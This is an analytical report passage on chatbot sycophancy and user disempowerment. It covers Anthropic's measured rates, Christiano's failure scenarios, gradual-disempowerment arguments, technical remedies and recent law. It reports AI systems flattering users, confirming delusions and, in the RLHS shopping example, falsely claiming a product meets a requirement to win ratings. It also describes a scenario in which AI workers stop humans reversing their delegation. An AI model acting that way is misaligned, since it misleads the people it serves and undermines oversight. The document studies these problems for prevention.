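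A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion as severe. For actions, a case was severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

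Anthropic published approximate rates in its own account of the research:

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The rate was below 1% in software development, which featured in about 40% of conversations.

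The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These counts are probably too low, because many people who regret a message never return to tell the chatbot.

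If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates, about 76,000 a day would carry a severe risk of distorting beliefs. A few heavy users could account for many of those conversations. Sharma and colleagues also expect rates to differ between companies, because their models behave differently and attract different people.

The ratings are approximate. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that rated everything "mild" would fail only on the severe cases.

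The researchers also applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings. Ratings were below average from users who seemed to have acted against their values, but this is partly circular because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret.

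The results suggest that a company can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to find conversations in which users were misled. But the ratings don't show that users liked being misled. Someone who gets a finished message to send to an estranged brother may be grateful for the help. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

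### Three loops

An effect on individuals could also grow over time if it fed back into the systems that caused it. This might happen in three main ways.

In the *choice loop*, people choose systems that please them, and using those systems makes them want more of the same. Ratings and experiments show that people often like agreement. Sharma and colleagues also saw something like the loop within single conversations. In most groups of conversations where Claude might distort users' beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. Users asked for validation, Claude gave it, and they built on it. But they studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the pattern continued from week to week. The loop also depends on people choosing chatbots for their agreeableness, and many may instead choose one because it is free or came with their phone.

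In the *competition loop*, a company judges its product by usage, a more agreeable product gains users, and rivals copy its agreeableness. The first step has the best evidence, since companies such as OpenAI have set usage targets. Nobody has shown that agreeableness takes many customers from rivals, or that rivals respond by copying it.

A small advantage also does not necessarily drive franker products out of the market. Suppose two chatbots, one agreeable and one frank, share all the users. Each month, 5% of the agreeable chatbot's users switch to the frank one, and 7% of the frank chatbot's users switch to the agreeable one. The agreeable chatbot's share settles at about 58% and the frank one's at about 42%, because at that point equal numbers switch in each direction. The frank company could survive comfortably on 42%, though its investors might still press it to imitate its rival.

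In the *data loop*, a system changes its users, and their changed behaviour becomes training data for the next system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example of AI output returning to training data. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional, defensive and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, readily imitated Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

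The Sydney case shows that a model's odd behaviour can spread to other models through public text. Users only had to find the conversations interesting enough to post, so the spread doesn't show that their beliefs or tastes had changed. Companies noticed the pattern and now usually train their models to avoid it.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts to invite such replies and applied best-of-N sampling to 32 replies for each. Choosing from more replies did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. So the reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not strongly favour the conversations that users rated highly, but it did little to prevent disempowering replies either. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the test could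 have missed a small effect.

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, as the data loop would cause. But the increase could also have come from users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems, or from more vulnerable people starting to leave ratings. People also complain less about basic failures as models improve, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which is hard to reconcile with a loop that makes the company's models steadily more agreeable.

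### When easily measured goals crowd out others

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, makes a broader argument that covers any goal that is easy to measure. Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an online post by a reader who doubts the argument, summarises it in roughly these steps:

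1. Goals that are easy to measure are generally easier to optimise than goals that are hard to measure.
2. This difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and the institutions they have built.
3. As AI becomes more powerful, easily measured goals will therefore advance faster than others, well past the point where they still reflect what people want.

An education ministry could use AI to test thousands of lesson plans and keep those that raise exam marks. It has no comparable way to find the lessons that leave pupils curious ten years later. Better AI would then improve exam marks much faster than curiosity.

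The evidence for the first step is strong, because a training algorithm needs something it can score. The second step is plausible but less certain, because AI can also make hard things easier to measure. A language model could read every pupil's essays and look for original questions, which no ministry could afford to pay people to do. But its scores would be another proxy, and pupils might learn to write questions that only sound original.

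The third step, in which exams crowd out curiosity, happens only if someone keeps rewarding higher marks, as a league table would. Suppose a school spends 20 hours a week on exam preparation, and AI makes that preparation five times as effective. The school could get the same marks in 4 hours and spend the other 16 on something else. Better optimisation of a measured goal can therefore free up resources for other goals when people want to reach a certain level rather than score as high as possible.

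People must also fail to correct the problem. In the comments on his post, Christiano says that when things go wrong, the results might still look fine to the people checking them, and that understanding the deeper problem might require facts humans can't comprehend. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that people who had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers might have no alternative to them, and that the workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. He was describing systems far more powerful than any chatbot or feed whose effects researchers have measured. Companies have been able to correct some of those measured systems, as when Facebook reduced the weight of angry reactions and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update.

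Carl Shulman objected in the same discussion that this middle stage would not last. If AI were fairly well aligned, he argued, people would immediately use it to improve alignment and largely reverse harms such as Facebook's manipulation in pursuit of clicks. If they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano had said earlier in the discussion that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His argument describes how failure might happen without forecasting that it is likely.

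### When institutions need people less

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who worked on the study of Claude conversations, also wrote with Kulveit and others about the danger of institutions no longer needing people. The group argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote, buy things and protest, and partly because these institutions depend on people's work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for instance, has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them.

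If AI did most of the work, people would lose this influence. Companies that gave AI more control would outcompete those that kept strict human oversight. They could then use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in their favour, which would make the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future, even if no AI system deliberately seized power.

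Kulveit and colleagues' premise that institutions treat people well partly because they need them has some historical support but is hard to test. Some states that live on oil revenue have little need for their citizens' taxes and give citizens little say in government. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state becomes somewhat less dependent on its people. Norway still needs its people's labour, though, and as Kulveit and colleagues say, nobody has seen what happens when a state no longer needs it.

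The premise that AI will replace most human work is a forecast that people can check over time. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for more than a century, and that share should eventually fall a long way if the argument is right. A fall would not prove the rest of the argument, because people could still own shares in AI companies or vote for redistribution.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI long before they lose control, perhaps because they have heard predictions like these. This is a reasonable objection to predicting a gradual loss of control with confidence, but it is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and the way societies learn to resist new dangers. They argue that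 AI would weaken or outpace these corrections. Neither side estimates how strong the corrections would be, so the disagreement remains open.

Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much distortion of individuals' judgement, so this argument does not depend on flattering chatbots. They do suggest that the two could be connected, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the people in those teams no longer acted on their own values. But a finding that chatbots mislead some users would not show that institutions are about to stop needing people.

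### Reasons to doubt a large effect

People can discount flattery when they notice it, and dissatisfied users can switch to a franker chatbot. Many ChatGPT users complained within days of the flattering update. Anthropic (2026) reports that Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, one of three outside groups it allowed to analyse Claude usage data, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted the output before using it. These are good reasons to reject the idea that users believe whatever they read. But people can't discount flattery they don't notice, and satisfied users have little reason to switch. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs went on giving good ratings. The Stanford researchers also found that over half of the conversations involved handing over consequential tasks.

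Companies also lose money if their products are unreliable. A business that pays for code will leave a supplier whose code keeps failing, so competition can reward honesty as well as flattery. This pressure is strongest where customers can check the work, as they can in software, which is also where Sharma and colleagues found little risk. A person who asks whether their partner is manipulative cannot test the answer, so a company may lose little business by giving a bad one. Accuracy learnt in programming might carry over to personal advice, but a developer would have to check that it does.

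Earlier fears about media often proved exaggerated. In the 1950s American campaigners blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. More recently, researchers altered people's Facebook feeds in large experiments and detected no change in political attitudes. This history is a good reason to start with modest expectations, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots, which reply to each user's own situation. The Facebook experiments also could not detect effects that reached everyone through what other people posted. And a fear can look exaggerated afterwards partly because people acted on it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies learnt to cope with spam and online radicalisation slowly and painfully.

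Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that the word "sycophancy" is misleading because a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage, and a language model has no interests to advance. They prefer *complacency*, a tendency to leave users' claims unchallenged because training has rewarded agreement. They think this term would draw attention to the developers who chose the rewards, and to behaviour researchers can measure, such as how often a model accepts a false premise or volunteers a correction.

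Germani and Spitale are right that talk of motives can misplace blame. But the harm to a user doesn't depend on whether the model has a motive, and researchers can define sycophancy by behaviour alone, as this report does. "Complacency" also seems too mild for some of the evidence, since a model that answers a persecution fantasy with "CONFIRMED" is doing more than failing to object. Germani and Spitale do accept that there is a social problem. They describe a loop in which users return to agreeable chatbots and companies respond by making them more agreeable, but they don't measure it.

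### What data would show an effect on a population

Usage records alone aren't enough to answer these questions. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot saw only categories and percentages. This protected users' privacy but made it hard to catch errors by the model that sorted the conversations. Such records also omit people who don't use the chatbot and what users do after a conversation ends.

In a better test, researchers would randomly assign whole towns to a more or less agreeable version of a chatbot for several months. They would then survey a random sample of residents, including non-users, because people influence one another. They would measure outcomes that don't depend on ratings, such as the accuracy of people's beliefs, their trust in doctors, or whether they had made up after a quarrel. They would repeat the survey some months after the trial to see whether any effect had faded.

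The surveys would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group. To detect a rise from 2.3% to 2.9% in the share of people beyond a fixed threshold, they would need about 11,000 per group. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another.

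The same trial could test the data loop. The company could train one model on ratings from towns with the more agreeable version and an otherwise identical model on ratings from the other towns. For a fair comparison, people in both sets of towns would have to rate the same responses. If the model trained on ratings from the first set of towns turned out more agreeable, the chatbot would have changed its users in a way that affected the next model.

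## Changing what is optimised

Developers can change what a system is rewarded for without first running a trial in whole towns. Remedies mentioned in earlier sections include credit for abstaining, a trust region for preference shifts, safety data and judge filters, and rebalanced preference data. Others change the reward model's scores, when people give feedback, the trained model itself or the signal used to rank a feed. Courts and regulators can also penalise some ways of raising a score.

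### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues, whose theorem predicts when training makes a model more sycophantic, also worked out the smallest correction to the reward that would prevent this. They require that when a prompt contains a false belief, the trained model agrees no more often than the original model did. Many policies would meet this requirement, including one that refuses to answer. They choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, which preserves as much as possible of what the training taught. The derivation has three steps:

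1. RLHF gives each response a weight of $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Let $m_1$ be the average weight of the original model's agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average weight of its correcting ones. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.
2. A policy can differ from the RLHF policy in how often it agrees, and in which responses it uses when it agrees or corrects. The requirement concerns only how often it agrees, so the closest permitted policy changes nothing else.
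3. Subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies their weights by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$ and leaves their relative probabilities alone. To restore the original odds, $e^{-\beta\lambda}$ must equal $m_0/m_1$.

The penalty is therefore

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

It is zero when training would reduce agreement anyway.

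In the earlier example where agreement earned 1 and correction earned 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 40%. The penalty needed isn't always the difference between the average rewards. In the example where corrections usually earned 0 but occasionally earned 3, agreement earned 0.85 more on average, but a penalty of 0.33 is enough at an optimisation strength of 1, and no penalty is needed at a strength of 2. A developer who increases the optimisation strength therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

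Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

To apply either version, a developer must detect during training whether a response endorses the user's view and whether that view is false. Detecting endorsement is difficult because people often imply their views, and a neutral reply can look like mild endorsement. Detecting false views may be harder, since a developer who could do so reliably would already have solved much of the problem. Without that check, the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right. Any detector will make mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against it may learn to exploit its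 mistakes.

They didn't test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment with a similar one. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic responses from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, then chose feedback on 300 poems using best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of N candidates. For each poem, the user claimed to like it, claimed to dislike it, or gave no opinion. As N rose to 32, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward and less under the corrected one.

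This is good evidence that such a penalty can work under moderate pressure. But Papadatos and Freedman tested a different penalty from the one in the theorem, because they set its size by a rule of thumb and a poem's quality is not a false belief. They also left for later work how much the penalty reduces performance. Choosing the best of 32 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 2.5, and they note that probes can be brittle. Longer training might produce flattery that the probe does not detect.

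### Deference that training didn't create

A rule against increasing sycophancy does not remove any sycophancy the original model already had. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from before any training on feedback to the final release. The study used multiple-choice questions with an added claim such as "I think the answer is B", or attributed the claim to a professor or an unreliable stranger.

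Every original model already deferred to such claims, and more to the professor than to unreliable sources. But the original models mostly kept their correct answers when the user merely objected, while every model with further training gave way more often than the original it came from. The penalty is therefore better suited to preventing models from giving way to objections than from deferring to such claims. The evidence is mixed, though, since Yao and colleagues cite a study in which small original models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged.

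They also point out that counting changed answers can miss a user's influence. Suppose a model favours its own answer over another by 3 units of log-odds, and a user's claim reduces that lead by 2. The answer stays the same, but it would have changed if the lead had been 1. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore reduce the number of changed answers without reducing the user's influence, and a company that tracked only changed answers might wrongly believe it had fixed the problem.

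Suppressing deference can also stop a model from learning from its user. A good model would keep a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one without evidence, but change a wrong answer when the user supplies a relevant passage. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested models with both kinds of follow-up message in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*.

Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on EX-FEVER, a set of fact-checking questions, made it give way 32.9 percentage points less often. But it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when the user supplied a reference note. This would leave most users worse off. For example, someone who pastes in the current dosage from a medicine's leaflet wants the chatbot to change its answer.

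The trade-off can sometimes be avoided. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the same training made the model both firmer and more responsive to evidence. Training for both goals together on EX-FEVER cut yielding by 26.4 points and slightly improved correction. But for every model tested, joint training failed to improve both abilities on at least one of the four datasets, and for Qwen3-8B it failed to do so on three. Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours depend on many of the same internal components, which may explain why they are hard to separate.

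The right setting may also differ between models. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used probes to detect where models that write out their reasoning commit to an answer. In one model, sycophantic commitments were 13.5 percentage points easier to detect than correct ones. In the others, the gap was 3.1 to 6.3 points, so an intervention tuned on the first model could interrupt sound reasoning in the rest.

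### Feedback after the consequences

Ratings would be harder to game if people gave them after finding out what happened. A diner who rates a booking assistant after the meal knows whether there was a table. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose training on such ratings, and simulating the consequences when waiting for real ones would be slow or harmful.

The main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see each product's features. In ordinary RLHF the customer rates the conversation straight away, so the assistant can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, or RLHS, the customer first decides what to buy, then learns from a second model whether the purchase met the requirement, and only then gives a rating.

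The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the assistant said. If the assistant could persuade the simulator as well as the customer, training would reward lying again. A simulator that is merely inaccurate does less damage, because the assistant can't make its errors more favourable by talking.

Liang and colleagues used a language model in place of human raters during training, then tested the finished assistants on 200 people. True utility was 0 if a person bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the person paid. Someone who paid \$800 when the cheapest suitable option cost \$600 would score 0.75.

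| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first. A company that relied on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one, even though customers who used the other one ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

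The test covered only ten shopping scenarios with scripted replies, and anybody could check whether a television had 8K resolution. Simulating whether someone will be glad in five years that they left their husband is much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate method. A simulator trained on stories might also reward advice that leads to a satisfying plot.

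Hindsight is also unreliable when the assistant can change what the person values, as in the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Delayed ratings are therefore most trustworthy when the later information is a fact, such as whether the code ran or the table existed.

### Switching off attention heads

Developers can also alter a finished model. Language models contain many *attention heads*, small components that move information from one part of the text to another. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) looks for the heads that carry a user's opinion to the place where the model chooses its answer.

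The researchers ran each question with and without a false opinion, then copied one attention head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this restored the correct answer, the head had helped to cause the mistake. To identify heads that simply retrieve answers, they also ran the questions with no opinion and the answers' letters swapped. In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the heads that carried the opinion came earlier in the network than those that retrieved the answer, so it seemed possible to remove the opinion heads without damaging the retrieval heads.

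The researchers then *ablated* individual heads by setting their output to zero. They used science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user stated a particular false opinion.

| Model | Largest gain in accuracy when the user was wrong | Largest loss when the user gave no opinion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
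| Gemma-2-9B | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The gains and losses may come from different heads, but together they give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose ablating a head in Llama raised accuracy by 44 points on questions where a false opinion would have misled the model and lowered it by 6 points on all the others. Overall accuracy would then rise only if more than about 12% of questions were of the first kind. Ablating several heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and reduced accuracy only slightly, although the opinion was spread across more heads in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama.

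A bare "Are you sure?" worked differently. In Llama, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as for a stated opinion, and some of the others seemed to suppress the model's first answer. Switching off the heads that carry opinions could therefore leave this kind of sycophancy largely intact. Switching them off would presumably also make the model worse at using a correct opinion, the problem Ma and colleagues found with training.

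Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten main opinion heads were already present in Llama's original version, but the effect of the strongest heads more than doubled after further training. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that deference begins early, and suggests that later training can strengthen it. All these results concern short factual questions, and nobody has shown that removing a few heads would make a chatbot more honest about personal matters such as a family quarrel.

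### Other ways to rank a feed

A platform can optimise for users' answers to a question such as "Do you want to see posts like this?" rather than for clicks. Few users answer surveys, so the platform trains a model on the answers it gets to predict everyone else's. In a 2021 company blog post, Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, described how YouTube asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted watch time as valued only if the video got four or five, and predicted the missing ratings. The prediction is still a proxy for what users value, and viewers who like answering surveys may have unusual tastes.

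Ranking by stated preference can also narrow what people see. If a reader gives posts from her own political side 4 out of 5 on average and those from the other side 2, a feed of her ten highest-rated posts may contain nothing from the other side, however polite those posts are. Much the same happened when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets this way. A platform could instead fix the share of posts from each side and use stated preferences only to choose posts within each side, but someone would have to decide the shares.

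Another method rewards approval from people who usually disagree, and researchers call it *bridging-based ranking*. The best-known use is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. In simplified form, the software predicts rater $u$'s verdict on note $n$ as

$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The software infers $f_u$ and $f_n$, the viewpoints of the rater and the note, from patterns in the votes. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the approval that a shared viewpoint doesn't explain, and a note needs a high $i_n$ to appear on the post.

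Suppose 700 raters have viewpoint +1 and 300 have viewpoint −1. Note A gets approval from 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, and note B from 65% of each. Note A wins an ordinary vote by 69.5% to 65%. But with $\mu$ and $i_u$ set to zero, note A has $i_n = 0.525$ and $f_n = 0.425$, while note B has $i_n = 0.65$ and $f_n = 0$, so note B wins because its $i_n$ is higher.

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) tested an early version on Twitter. People who saw notes selected in this way were significantly less likely to reshare the posts the notes were attached to than people who didn't see the notes. The study measured behaviour on a real platform, but only for corrections attached to posts, and ordering a whole feed this way might have different effects.

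Bridging makes it harder for one faction to win by numbers alone, but it rewards agreement between groups rather than accuracy. A correct note may never appear if one side dislikes it, and a mistake that both sides share can pass easily. Organised raters could also vote against their usual side on unimportant notes so that the software misclassifies their viewpoint, then exploit that error when voting on important ones.

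### Optimising for well-being

These remedies don't settle what a chatbot should aim for when someone asks for life advice. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

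The paper presents an argument without experiments, but it suggests how developers might train such a mode. The option that needs the fewest resources is to score each reply for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A developer could also train a model to predict outcomes from part of a conversation. The option that needs the most resources is to compare whole conversations by their results, such as less regret or more progress towards a goal.

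In the paper's example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a sensible reply the first time, but repeating it for weeks could delay an honest look at the relationship, which would not show up in ratings of individual replies.

Letting users choose a role only partly settles who defines well-being. A user might choose "coach", but the company would still decide which habits count as good coaching and how hard to push. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can steer people even when the mode is optional, and they want outsiders to audit those choices. They also want limits on harm to others, since advice that makes a user happier may be unfair to someone he complains about, such as a brother, who has not been consulted and may not know the conversation took place.

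One proposal is to measure well-being by surveying willing users again after days or weeks. Researchers already have questionnaires for this, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. But a person's life satisfaction depends far more on their health, job and family than on a chatbot. A company would need about 6,300 completed surveys in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. If one user in ten replied, it would have to contact about 63,000 people per group. A large company could do that to compare two versions of a chatbot, but it would learn little about whether any particular reply had helped.

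Well-being scores would also become a proxy as soon as developers trained on them. Suppose half of users get better and half get worse, but the survey is answered by 40% of the first group and only 10% of the second. Then 80% of the answers report improvement. A chatbot could raise its score further by driving unhappy users away, or by persuading people to expect less from life. A model trained to help people tolerate uncertainty might learn to say "it's complicated" to someone who needs to leave a violent partner.

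Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. That order seems right, but it would be better still if a company permanently kept at least one good measure out of training to check the others against. Follow-up surveys also raise a privacy problem, because a chatbot that follows up on a user's divorce has to keep a record of it.

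Under the proposal, companies would have to say what they were optimising for, and critics could then argue with the definition. This is a clear advantage over the present arrangement, because users can't easily object to a target for daily visits if they don't know it exists.

### What the law requires and what courts have decided

Most laws in this area regulate a product's design or warnings rather than the reward used to train it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

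The European Commission has used the Act against features that hold users' attention. TikTok had a scheme that gave users points for activities such as watching videos, and in August 2024 the Commission made the company's promise to withdraw it from the EU legally binding. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

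In March 2026, two American juries reached verdicts against social media companies. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, and set penalties of \$375 million. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her \$6 million in total. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial, so the jury didn't decide whether they were liable.

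A verdict like this applies to particular companies and rests on the evidence in one case. Appeal courts can overturn it, and it doesn't establish the average effect of a feed on teenagers. It can still change what companies optimise, because a design that earns an extra dollar per user is less attractive if it also brings thousands of lawsuits.

The claims against OpenAI are allegations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company in California, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Seven more suits followed in November, including one by Allan Brooks, the man who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. In separate cases, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families,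 which does not establish whether the families' claims were true.

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it lets people sue over violations that injure them. An earlier draft of the California law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. A company can therefore give the required reminders and still choose whichever version of its chatbot brings people back most often.

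China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt more directly with what systems are optimised for. It would have barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A ban on a design goal is hard to enforce from outside, because a system can produce dependence even when its developers aim only for engagement.

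To enforce such a ban, a regulator would need to see how the company trains and selects its models. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former US consumer protection officials, lists questions that would help. They include how a company separates accuracy from user satisfaction during training, whether executives' pay depends on user growth, and whether the company has tested how sycophancy affects the number of people who return. The last question would be especially useful, because a company that has run the test knows how many returning users it would lose by making its models more honest.
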